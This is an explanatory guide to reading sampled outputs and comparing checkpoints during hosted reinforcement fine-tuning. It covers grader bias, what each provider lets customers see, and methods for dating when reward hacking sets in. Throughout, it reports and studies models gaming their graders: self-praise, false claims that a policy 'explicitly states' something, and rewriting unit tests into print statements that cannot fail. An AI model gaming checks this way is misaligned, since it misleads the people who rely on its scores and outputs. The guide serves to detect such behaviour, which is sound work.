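# Reading sampled outputs and comparing checkpoints during hosted reinforcement fine-tuning

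## Why the reward curve is not enough

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a large language model to a task by trial and error. The model answers each prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, without anyone writing ideal answers for the model to copy. In hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider such as Microsoft or Amazon runs the training on its own machines. The customer supplies the prompts and the grader, which uses code, a model prompt or both to turn each answer into a number.

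The customer's goals shape the model's training only through the grader's score. A firm that wants correct answers to security questionnaires gets a model trained to score well on the firm's grader, and these aims differ wherever the grader gives a high score to a bad answer. Most customers follow a job by watching the reward curve, a plot of the mean score against training time. The curve rises when the answers improve, but it also rises when the model finds a way to score higher without improving them. Somebody has to read the model's outputs to tell which has happened.

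### One training step

OpenAI illustrates the method in its developer guide with a fictional company, Copernicus, that wants a model to answer questions about its security policy. One prompt is "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The model must return a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. Half of the score comes from a string check, which gives 1 if the label matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other half comes from a second language model, GPT-4o, which receives the policy and a marking scheme and scores the explanation from 0 to 1.

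A training step is one round of sampling, scoring and updating. The service takes a batch of prompts and samples several outputs for each. An output is what the model returns for one prompt or, if the model uses tools such as a search engine or a database, the whole recorded sequence of actions and replies. A rollout is an output that the service samples during training and scores with the grader. Suppose three of the four rollouts for the prompt about the security team have the right label, with explanations worth 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the fourth has the wrong label, with an explanation worth 0.5. Their scores are 1.0, 0.875, 0.625 and 0.25.

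The service then changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's service does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. In its standard form the comparison is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

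Here the mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation about 0.286, so the four advantages are roughly +1.09, +0.65, −0.22 and −1.53. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The third rollout becomes less likely even though it had the right label, because its reward was below the group mean.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. If the grader added 0.1 to every answer's score, no advantage would change, so the increase would not affect training. But if some answers contain a phrase that earns them an extra 0.1, the update strengthens that phrase just as it would strengthen a correct fact, because the advantage formula includes the score but not the reason for it.

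The service periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that training step. It also runs validation by sampling outputs on prompts kept out of training and scoring them with the same grader, so the customer has both a training and a validation reward curve. OpenAI cautions that the mean training reward can vary widely between steps because each step draws different prompts. Validation uses the same prompts each time, so its mean reward is steadier.

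### What a score is made of

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge model gives to an output as a sum:

score = true quality + grader bias + noise

True quality is how well the output does the task. Noise is the part of the score that varies at random when a judge model scores the same text twice. Bias is everything else that systematically moves the score, such as a preference for long answers, flattery, or statements that the answer is correct.

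Averaging removes most of the noise but does not reduce the bias. If the noise on one score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a validation run covers 100 prompts with five outputs each, the noise left in the mean is about 0.2/√500, or 0.009, provided that the errors are independent. Apart from this noise, the curve shows the mean true quality plus the mean bias, and its slope is the sum of their slopes. The customer therefore cannot tell from the curve alone how much of a change in reward comes from quality and how much from bias.

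Code graders have biases too, even though they have no noise. One grader in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is a string check that gives 1 whenever the output contains the reference answer. If answers are free text, a model could pass this check on every Copernicus question by writing "yes, no, needs review". A judge model's marking scheme can also reward answers that don't serve the intended purpose, a problem that can exist before any training starts. In OpenAI's example, the explanation "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" earns 0.5, although the policy doesn't mention data in transit. A company that might have to defend that sentence to a client would probably give it 0.

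An exploit is a behaviour that raises the grader's score without doing the task better, and reward hacking means learning an exploit. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, as a run in which mean bias rises while mean true quality stays level or falls. The looser definition is more useful to a customer because a model can learn both an exploit and some real skill in the same run.

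Validation prompts can expose memorisation of the training prompts, since memorised answers do not help on new ones. They offer less protection against reward hacking, because the same grader scores both sets. Microsoft tells customers that a marked divergence between the reward metrics may be a sign of reward hacking, while AWS describes rising training reward with falling validation reward as a sign of overfitting. The AWS interpretation fits better, because a habit that earns points on any prompt raises both curves. Divergence is worth investigating, but agreement between the curves is not evidence that the grader is sound.

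### Two runs with the same mean

In a hypothetical variant of the Copernicus task, the customer drops the label and has a judge model score free-text answers from 0 to 1. Two runs start from the same model with slightly different settings, and both raise the mean validation reward from 0.6 to 0.8. The last column shows the true quality of Run B's answers, which a customer would not have.

| Question | Start | Run A | Run B | Run B, true quality |
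|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dedicated security team? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Is stored data encrypted? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Is data encrypted in transit? | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Was there a penetration test in the last year? | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The policy covers the first two questions but not the others, which the starting model tended to guess at. Run A's model has learned to recognize these gaps. On encryption in transit, it writes: "The policy covers encryption of stored data and does not mention data in transit, so this needs review." Run B's model still guesses, writing: "As the Copernicus Product Security Policy explicitly states, all customer data is encrypted in transit and at rest." The opening clause exploits the judge, which gives higher scores to answers that cite the policy. Run B's model now cites the policy everywhere,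 even on questions the policy doesn't cover.

Run B's problem does not show up in the breakdown by question, because its largest gains are on the questions where the starting model was weakest, as a customer would hope. Anyone who checks its sentence about encryption against the policy will see the problem immediately.

Real training logs have no column for true quality, so Wang and colleagues built a setting in which they could approximate it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a score with two parts. One judge marked the output in the ordinary way, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 when it found a single planted feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. They tested four kinds of feature on two sets of tasks (following instructions and answering health questions), and in six of the eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus. In those six, the total score,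 which is all a customer of a hosted service would have seen, kept rising while the ordinary judge's mark levelled off or fell.

The ordinary judge is itself a model with biases, and its score is used only as a working reference for quality. Results on separate benchmarks support its scores, however. On a strict test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and a model trained without a planted bias reached 33.3, while the model that had learned to praise itself fell to 23.7. On the health tasks, the damage could be harder to notice. The clean run reached 47.4, but a run with a planted preference for certain words still rose from 42.8 to 44.4, so a customer who compared only its first and last models would have called it a success.

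A second automatic judge may not catch the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested their models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge model compares answers in pairs. The self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model and two points above the clean run. They suspect that the habits it learned happened to suit that judge too. Planted biases are cruder than natural ones, which overlap and can't be turned on or off, so the experiment probably makes the split look clearer than it would be in a commercial job.

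### Reading against the purpose of the task

Manual inspection means that a person reads outputs from several points in training and judges them against the purpose of the task, not against the grader. In practice, readers can easily slip into using the grader's marking scheme, and they will then tend to repeat its mistakes. For example, Run B's answer is fluent, specific and apparently grounded in the policy, but the reader still has to ask whether Copernicus could send it to a client.

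Human readers have biases and noise too, but training never rewarded the model for pleasing them. Over thousands of rollouts, the updates reinforce whatever the grader scores too highly, with no comparable feedback from an outside reader. The outside reader's advantage shrinks where reader and grader share a weakness, for instance if a confident tone sways both.

The providers recommend reading sampled outputs. OpenAI warns in its guide that a model may have learned to "reward hack your grader" and so score well without being correct, and it advises customers to look closely at the last validation run and compare it with earlier ones. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, a page from 2025, advises customers to review sample outputs because the mean reward may not reflect performance if the grader is unsuitable. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft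 (2026) told customers to inspect outputs throughout training rather than wait for the final scores. It warned of evaluation scores that improve while the visible quality of the outputs gets worse, for example when a call to the wrong tool still passes a pattern check. None of this advice specifies how many outputs to read or how to compare them.

### Who offers the service in December 2026

OpenAI, whose guide is among the fullest public descriptions of reinforcement fine-tuning, is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Under OpenAI's current timeline, the remaining customers will be unable to create jobs from 6 January 2027.

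OpenAI appears to have ended reinforcement fine-tuning already. It offered the method only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, and the company's newer list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the model. Evals, the OpenAI product where customers could read the outputs of their validation runs, was due to close on 30 November.

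Microsoft sells training of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and sets its own retirement dates. Under its mid-2026 schedule, the o4-mini base model retired on 16 October, but existing customers can keep training it until at least 16 April 2027 and use the trained models until 16 October 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, the other option on Azure, moved out of preview in May, with access by approval only (Microsoft, 2026), and the base model is due to retire on 6 February 2027. Under this schedule, new customers without approval have no OpenAI model to train on Azure.

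Most of the models Amazon has been adding for reinforcement fine-tuning are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Its Bedrock service offers reinforcement fine-tuning of Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Another Amazon service, SageMaker AI, added twelve more open-weight models in March, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). They range from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to gpt-oss-120b.

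OpenAI's interface for running fine-tuning jobs will remain in use after its own service ends. In February 2026, AWS announced that it had extended Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models and added APIs compatible with OpenAI's. A customer moving between the two services still works with jobs, events and checkpoints, but the services may differ in how much of the model's text they let the customer read.

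## What a hosted job lets the customer read

A hosted job samples thousands of outputs, and the customer can usually read only some of them. OpenAI has documented its arrangement in the most detail, and Azure's is much the same.

### Validation runs

When a customer started a job, OpenAI created a linked evaluation in its Evals product. Each validation step added a validation run containing the prompts, the model's outputs and the grader's results. By the end, the customer could compare the model's outputs for one prompt, such as the question about encryption in transit, throughout training.

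A reader who sees each output next to its score can judge the grader as well as the model. In a worked example on medical questions, OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the finished model's answers beside the reference answers and the scores. One answer, "carotid duplex ultrasound", scored 0.55 against the reference "carotid doppler", a closely related name. A reader who saw only the score might think the answer was half right, but the similarity of the two terms suggests that the grader was harsh. OpenAI's *Graders* also describes a format in which a judge model writes out the steps behind its score, which may show what it gave credit for.

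The customer could read the validation outputs, but the model learned from the training rollouts. For those, OpenAI's record gave only averages and totals, covering rewards, errors, timings and tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). In one such record that OpenAI prints from a real job, the token figures imply that the service scored about 500 training rollouts and 20 validation outputs at step 10, so the customer could read 20 of roughly 520 outputs. The training rollouts averaged 3,330 tokens of reasoning and a reward of 0.42, while the validation outputs averaged 1,949 tokens and 0.68.

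This gap matters most when an exploit depends on the prompt. Suppose the reference answers to Copernicus's training questions about subcontractors are so vague that the judge accepts any vague reply. The model could learn to be vague about subcontractors, and nobody would see it in validation runs that have no questions about them. A new exploit is also more likely to appear among 500 rollouts than among 20 outputs.

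### How much text a job produces

Two settings control the amount of validation text. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference for its programming interface, defines `eval_interval` as the number of training steps between evaluation runs and `eval_samples` as the number of outputs to generate. Microsoft explains in its 2025 guide to o4-mini that the second number applies to each validation prompt. The total is therefore

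outputs to read = (training steps / eval_interval) × validation prompts × eval_samples

Under that guide, a customer could validate every 1 to 25 steps and sample 1 to 10 outputs per prompt. The defaults were to validate every step and sample 5 outputs. A job with 100 training steps and 100 validation prompts would produce 50,000 outputs at the defaults and 400 at the lowest settings. In Microsoft's newer documentation, both settings default to "auto", which leaves the choice to the service. A customer who intends to read the outputs should set both numbers.

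OpenAI's medical example ran validation every five steps on 100 prompts, with one output per prompt. With a single output, a reader cannot tell whether the model usually answers a prompt that way or did so once by chance. The published code also misspells the setting for outputs per prompt as `etest_samples`, so anyone who copied it should check how many outputs each run contains. Frequent validation also takes time. In OpenAI's example record, evaluating 20 outputs took 102 seconds of a 732-second step.

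### Which checkpoints survive

Saved outputs cover only the prompts that the customer put in the validation set. To try a new prompt on an earlier version of the model, the customer needs that version's checkpoint. OpenAI made a full checkpoint at each validation step but kept only the three with the highest mean validation reward.

This rule favours checkpoints that have learned an exploit. Suppose a model improves at the intended task for 40 steps, raising its reward from 0.60 to 0.70, and then learns an exploit that raises it to 0.85 by step 100. The three checkpoints the service keeps will probably all come from after step 40, so it will have deleted the step-40 checkpoint, which the customer might prefer to deploy and which a reader needs for comparison. The starting model remains available, but it lacks the skill gained in the first 40 steps, so comparing it with the final model doesn't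 separate the effects of that skill from those of the exploit.

Validating more often gives the customer more text to read, but it makes the problem worse because this rule then keeps checkpoints that are closer together. If the reward rises steadily and validation runs at every step, the checkpoints kept are from steps 98, 99 and 100, which are almost the same model. If validation runs every 25 steps, they are from steps 50, 75 and 100.

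OpenAI told customers to wait until a job had succeeded before opening its ordinary checkpoints, so the documented way to query a model partway through was to pause the job. OpenAI then saved a snapshot at the current step, screened it for safety and made it available like any other fine-tuned model. The customer could query it and resume training from the same point. A customer who pauses only at the first sign of trouble gets a snapshot of a model that may already have learned the exploit, so at least one pause has to come while the job still looks healthy.

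The text of a validation run remains available after its checkpoint is deleted only if someone has saved it. OpenAI scheduled existing evaluations to become read-only on 31 October 2026, a month before the planned closure of Evals, and recommended moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. Promptfoo can send prompts to a model that still exists, but it cannot generate outputs from a deleted checkpoint. On any service, it is safest to download each validation run as it finishes, keeping the training step, prompt, output and score together.

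### Access to the model's reasoning

A reasoning model such as o4-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for these tokens but cannot see them through the API. They can request a summary instead, as OpenAI did with its finished medical model. Training had raised that model's average reasoning length on the test questions from 424 tokens to 1,820. In one case about staging a tumour, the summary of the trained model's reasoning went through the staging rules in order, whereas the base model's summary gave a quick answer with little explanation.

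The same limit seems to have applied during training. OpenAI's training records gave the average number of reasoning tokens but none of the text. The fields that OpenAI lists as available to the grader are the output as text or structured data, the tool calls, the response choices and any audio. Reasoning is not among them, so customers probably could not collect it through the grader either, though OpenAI states no such policy alongside the list.

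To get a summary from partway through training, a customer therefore had to query a paused snapshot or a surviving checkpoint. The model would then reason afresh and write a new answer, so the summary could not explain a puzzling output already in the validation run. Summaries can also be missing. An apparent staff reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as known behaviour for two other reasoning models, o3 and o3-pro, especially when a request includes tools.

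Open-weight models avoid this restriction, at least in principle. Under OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, companies that host these models through one of OpenAI's standard interfaces should return the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it. The same page rules this out for OpenAI's own hosted models "for the time being". A customer who wants to read the full reasoning has a reason to choose an open-weight model, even though the text may not reveal an exploit.

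### Azure

Azure customers previously had to wait until training finished to evaluate a model. In August 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) announced a preview feature that links an evaluation to each job and shows the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint step while the job runs. Microsoft's newer documentation describes the linked evaluation but mentions only scores. Customers can open the first validation run early in the job to check that the prompts and responses are there.

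Pausing works much as it did at OpenAI. The job must have completed at least one training step, and Microsoft runs a safety evaluation before the customer can deploy the checkpoint. Azure also pauses a job automatically once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint and read its outputs before deciding whether to continue. This is a good time to read them because Azure applies no further cost limit after the job resumes.

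Azure's ordinary code graders run on Microsoft's machines without network access, so a customer cannot use them to collect training rollouts. OpenAI's code graders had the same restriction. Microsoft also has an endpoint grader in private preview, which sends each response to a remote server for scoring. A customer who runs that server could store every response it receives.

### Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker

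AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) describes live graphs of reward, loss and accuracy in Bedrock, but no display of sampled outputs. In AWS's walkthrough of the console, the customer first reads outputs after training, by deploying the model and trying sample prompts in a test window called the playground.

Bedrock customers can read the training rollouts, which OpenAI's customers could not see, by saving them from the grader. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that Bedrock sends the model's responses to a grader that the customer has deployed on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. The customer can add a few lines to the grader to save each prompt, response and score, along with a timestamp that helps show when in training the response was produced. This method requires a grader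 that runs the customer's own code, and AWS also lets customers choose a judge model with a built-in template.

AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, the SageMaker guide for Amazon's Nova models, tells customers to inspect sample outputs by hand after training and to test the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. During training, customers see metrics in MLflow, an experiment-tracking tool, including the percentages of responses with high, medium and low rewards. The guide advises comparing training rewards with validation rewards, but it also lists as a limitation that validation sets can't be used during training. Customers have to run separate evaluation jobs to get outputs on prompts the model has not trained on.

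SageMaker's Nova jobs also score responses through Lambda, so the same logging method should work. AWS suggests starting with 100 to 200 examples, eight responses per prompt and one pass through the data. That makes 800 to 1,600 rollouts, few enough that a small team can store them all and read a large share.

A finished Nova job gives the customer a storage path to the final checkpoint, which the customer can use for evaluation, deployment or further training. AWS's *Training job submission* explains that the customer has no direct access to the model's weights. The job also sets aside a separate store for intermediate checkpoints.

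### Services that show every rollout

A hosted provider can still show customers the training rollouts. Fireworks AI, another company that sells reinforcement fine-tuning, has a dashboard where customers can inspect individual rollouts during a job, according to its *Monitor Training*.

Some services, including Thinking Machines' Tinker and CoreWeave's serverless reinforcement learning service, leave the sampling loop to the customer. The provider supplies the computing power and updates the weights, while the customer's program requests outputs from the model, scores them and submits them for training. The program therefore handles every rollout and its score, and it can also receive the reasoning because these services train open-weight models. The customer has to do more engineering, and has a record to read only if the program saves one.

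| Service | Outputs | Scores | Reasoning | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | Validation outputs | Per validation output; averages for training | Summaries, by querying a saved model | Top three by validation reward, plus paused snapshots |
| Azure | Validation outputs | Per validation output; averages for training | Token counts during training | Automatic checkpoints and paused snapshots |
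| Amazon Bedrock | Training rollouts, if the customer's Lambda grader saves them | Graphs; per rollout through Lambda | Only what reaches the Lambda grader | Listed during the job; finished model available afterwards |
| SageMaker (Nova) | Training rollouts, if the customer's Lambda grader saves them | Averages and distribution; per rollout through Lambda | Only what reaches the Lambda grader | Final checkpoint; separate store for intermediate ones |
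| Tinker and CoreWeave | Every rollout | Every score | Full text | Current model available throughout the job |

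## Which checkpoints to read

In one run by Wang and colleagues, the model learned to end its answers to health questions with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. Many good answers end that way, so a reader who saw only the last checkpoint would have had no reason to object. The phrase looks suspicious only when compared with earlier outputs, where it was rare or absent until about step 90. It then spread quickly because one of the judges rewarded it.

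The final validation run, which OpenAI's guide singles out, is a good place to notice a habit because the model usually shows it most often by then. But a reader who opens only that run cannot tell whether the habit came from training or the starting model, or whether the answers got worse or were never better.

Comparing several checkpoints also removes some of the reader's own error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to measure reward hacking in which the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same outputs every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole score curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Likewise, a human reader who marks every answer 0.1 too low will misjudge the final checkpoint but still correctly measure the change since step 50. Comparing checkpoints does not remove the error if the exploit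 itself sways the reader.

### When six planted exploits took hold

The right spacing between readings depends on when exploits start and how fast they spread. Wang and colleagues could measure both because they had planted the exploits themselves. Since they recorded the ordinary judge's mark separately from the 0.5 bonus for the planted feature, they could calculate a reward gap for each training step t:

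G(t) = mean of (score − ordinary judge's mark) over the outputs at step t

Each output gains either 0.5 or nothing, so G(t) is half the share of outputs that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs earn it.

Their other measure, M(t), is the prevalence of the exploit among outputs with a total score of at least 0.99. They identify the exploit by matching fixed text patterns, and they leave M(t) undefined at steps with fewer than 20 outputs scoring that high. An output with the bonus needs only 0.49 from the ordinary judge to reach 0.99, so M(t) will tend to be higher than the prevalence among all outputs.

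The onset is the first step at which both measures, averaged over five neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds:

onset = first t at which G(t) ≥ g and M(t) ≥ m

The gap shows that training rewards the exploit, and M(t) shows that the exploit has become visible in the outputs that training favours. Wang and colleagues had no reason to prefer one pair of thresholds, so they tried twelve, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common of the twelve resulting onsets as the reference and used the earliest and latest as an interval around it. Five of the authors also labelled a sample of outputs without knowing the training step, and they largely agreed on how visible the exploits were.

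| Tasks | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

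The latest onset came seven times as far into training as the earliest, although the model, the training algorithm and the size of the bonus were the same. The odds ratio in the last column may explain why. It compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor outputs during the first 60 steps, before any of the exploits had become established. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good outputs. Within each set of tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already strengthens a feature that accompanies good answers, so the model soon produces it often enough to discover the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor outputs, so it had to spread while ordinary training discouraged it.

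Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but customers can still use the explanation to decide what to look for. In the Copernicus example, good answers cite the security policy more often than poor ones do, so the habit of citing it everywhere would probably spread early. A habit that looks out of place in a good answer may take hundreds of steps to spread. The size of the bonus also matters. The preference for certain words in health answers took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

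The exploits also spread at different speeds after onset. The favoured words in health answers went from 20% prevalence to 60% in 18 steps, so in two readings 100 steps apart, the exploit would probably be nearly absent in the first and dominant in the second. The fixed layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, an increase that a reader could easily miss. The layout seems to have been hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

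A customer can't assume that cheating will set in at the same step from one job to the next. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems that small Qwen models could pass by cheating. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated, a higher threshold than Wang and colleagues used. Onset shifted when they changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of rollouts per prompt, and more rollouts could make it come earlier. It varied even with identical settings. When they split ten identical runs into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24%, on average across eight recipes. Reading the starting model's outputs isn't enough to predict onset, since models that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach it.

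### Bracket-and-shrink

Wang and colleagues built an agent to find onsets without access to the separate marks. The agent was a language model with tools for reading training records and running calculations on them. It received each rollout's step, prompt, output and total score, along with the marking scheme. They describe three successful searches in detail and call their shared pattern "bracket-and-shrink".

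In the search through the health answers, for example, the agent first read samples from early, middle and late in training and found a candidate exploit, the "feel free" closing. It then counted how often the phrase occurred at a series of steps, which narrowed the rise to the interval between a step where the phrase was still rare and a later one where it was common. Finally, it examined the steps around the rise closely and put the onset at step 91, the same step as the reference.

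The same approach placed the start of a preference for words like "empower" at step 115 (the reference was 116) and the start of self-praise at step 480 (the reference was 478). The self-praise search depended more on reading, because praise can take many forms and word counts capture only some of them. This difference also applies to human readers. They can count a fixed phrase in every saved output within seconds using a text search, so they spend their time finding the phrase and checking that it adds nothing to the output. If they are looking for a kind of claim, they have to read for it at every step.

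An agent ran all of these searches, and Wang and colleagues infer from its behaviour how a human auditor should proceed. They report no trial of the workflow with human readers. They also caution that the successful cases mostly involved wording and structure, which leave visible traces. Still, the evidence they ask for would suit a human report equally well: a baseline where the exploit is weak or absent, a stretch where it rises sharply, and later outputs in which it persists and still earns reward.

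Wang and colleagues give an example of a failed search from an exploratory run with a different language model behind the agent. The agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the exploit, by then obvious, in the last one, but reported that step, 631, as the onset, when the reference onset was step 116. They call this pattern "first-and-last-only". A customer who trusted the reported onset might have deployed a checkpoint from step 500 as clean, nearly 400 steps after the exploit had taken hold.

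Reading only the first and last checkpoints is still enough for some purposes. It can show that the grader needs correcting, and a customer who plans to discard the whole run may not care when the problem began. The timing matters to someone who wants to keep an earlier checkpoint or decide how soon to read outputs from the next run.

A reader in a hurry is likely to make the same mistake as the failed agent. When Wang and colleagues limited their agent's tool calls, under the tightest limits it dated friendly closings and self-praise in the instruction-following run closer to the end of training. More searching brought those dates closer to the reference, but it did not help steadily in every run because the agent sometimes confused the target phrase with a general drift towards longer or more helpful-sounding answers.

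### Reading a 500-step job

Suppose Copernicus runs a 500-step training job with a validation run every 10 steps and 100 outputs per validation run. That gives 50 validation runs and 5,000 outputs. The reader decides to read 20 outputs from each validation run they open, although the right number depends on how rare an exploit they want to catch.

The sweep covers steps 20, 140, 260, 380 and 500. At step 500, almost every answer begins by saying that the policy "explicitly states" something, even when the policy never mentions the subject. This is a possible exploit, so the reader returns to all five samples and counts the answers that claim support the policy does not give. Such answers are rare at step 260 and common at step 380, so the reader keeps halving that interval, as evenly as the 10-step spacing between checkpoints allows.

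| Stage | Step | Outputs with the exploit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 20 | 0 |
| Sweep | 140 | 1 |
| Sweep | 260 | 1 |
| Sweep | 380 | 14 |
| Sweep | 500 | 18 |
| Halving | 320 | 1 |
| Halving | 350 | 9 |
| Halving | 330 | 2 |
| Halving | 340 | 5 |

If the reader counts the exploit as established once a quarter of the outputs show it, that happens between steps 330 and 340. But the counts at those steps, two and five out of 20, could differ by chance, so the reader takes another 20 outputs from each of steps 320, 330, 340 and 350. These 80 outputs, added to the 180 from the first nine readings, make 260, or about 5% of what the job produced. Taking 20 outputs from each of the 50 validation runs would have meant reading 1,000.

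Before the closer look, the amount of reading is

outputs read = outputs per reading × (sweep readings + log₂(sweep spacing / validation interval))

with the logarithm rounded up. Here that is 20 × (5 + 4), because log₂(120/10) is about 3.6. Halving the validation interval to 5 steps would double the number of saved runs but add only one reading to the search. Frequent validation therefore costs training time but very little of the reader's time.

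The customer might now want to deploy the checkpoint from step 320, if the service has kept it, but the last checkpoint before onset is not necessarily the best. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes and used a complete set to measure its real performance. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Outright cheating reached a quarter of outputs only at about step 164. Between those points, the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests without cheating but met only part of the full requirement. Anyone choosing a checkpoint should therefore judge answer quality at several points before onset, as well as check that the exploit is absent.

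Halving assumes that an exploit's prevalence only rises. If it rises, falls and rises again, the search will still end at a point where the exploit goes from rare to common, but this may not be the first such point. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this pattern in two small models training on coding problems. The models could rewrite the tests that graded them, and many rollouts tried this from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own programs could not pass the new tests. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail, and the exploit came to dominate. The pattern recurred in five repeats with each model.

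A sweep that started at step 20 would have begun in the quiet period and missed the early attempts, which were the best warning available. Reading outputs from the starting model or the first validation run guards against this and adds only one more reading. Counting failed and successful attempts separately also helps, since only successful ones earn reward and mark the exploit's onset. Each exploit needs its own count, because the model may find a grader's weaknesses at different times.

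### Short runs before a long one

Another approach is to stop training early to read the outputs. Kyle Corbitt, who founded the fine-tuning company OpenPipe and now leads serverless training at CoreWeave, describes this in *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Before any training, his team has the judge model score a batch of outputs. The customer looks at a few with very high scores and a few with very low ones, and the team rewrites the judge's instructions until the scores seem reasonable. They then train for 30 or 40 steps, usually long enough for the reward to start rising, and stop to read again. If the judge has been rewarding the wrong thing, such as excessive length, they correct it and run the training again. This typically takes three to eight rounds, after which they let the model train for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

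Corbitt says his team has no real trouble with reward hacking when it works this way. He argues that a model that finds a trick will use it as often as possible, so the trick soon appears in a random sample. He is one practitioner describing mostly narrow tasks and small models, his company sells the service, and he gives no figures for exploits that the short runs missed.

The experiment by Beigi and colleagues supports reading outputs again after every correction. They took a model that was already cheating and blocked two of its three loopholes. Within 60 steps, the model was exploiting whichever loophole remained in about half of its outputs or more. A reader who checked only for the blocked exploits would miss this.

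After the customer corrects the grader, restarting from the original model, or from a checkpoint well before the onset of cheating, is safer than continuing from a checkpoint that has learned to cheat. In another branch, Beigi and colleagues trained the cheating model on the complete tests for 80 steps, and the rate of cheating fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, the rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for a model starting from scratch. A model can therefore appear to have stopped cheating after the correction and still relapse quickly if any loophole remains.

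A short run can end before an exploit begins. A run of 30 to 40 steps would have ended before any of the six onsets that Wang and colleagues measured. In Corbitt's own example, the model took about 100 steps to start writing the same false headline for every story. However, the amount of training in a step varies between runs. OpenAI's example job scored about 500 rollouts per step, while most of the runs by Deng and colleagues used 256, so 40 steps of OpenAI's job involve about as many rollouts as 78 steps of Deng's runs. Short runs are best at exposing weaknesses that the starting model can exploit immediately, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

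Cost is the main argument for them. Corbitt says a typical run costs between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, cheap enough to repeat whenever the judge needs changing. Training larger models can cost far more. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of core training time for o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. If every step took 732 seconds, as in OpenAI's example record, a 35-step run would have cost about $710 and a 500-step run about $10,200.

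Three to eight runs of 35 steps total 105 to 280 steps, or 21% to 56% of a 500-step run. Suppose the short runs would catch any exploit serious enough to ruin the long one, and the customer would otherwise discover it only at the end and have to start again. The short runs then save money if the chance of such an exploit is above 21% for three runs or 56% for eight. A chance that high seems plausible for a new judge model with untested instructions, but less so for a grader that has already been used in several long jobs without such an exploit. Reading outputs during the long run weakens the case for short runs, because a customer who finds the exploit at step 140 can stop there and lose only 140 steps.

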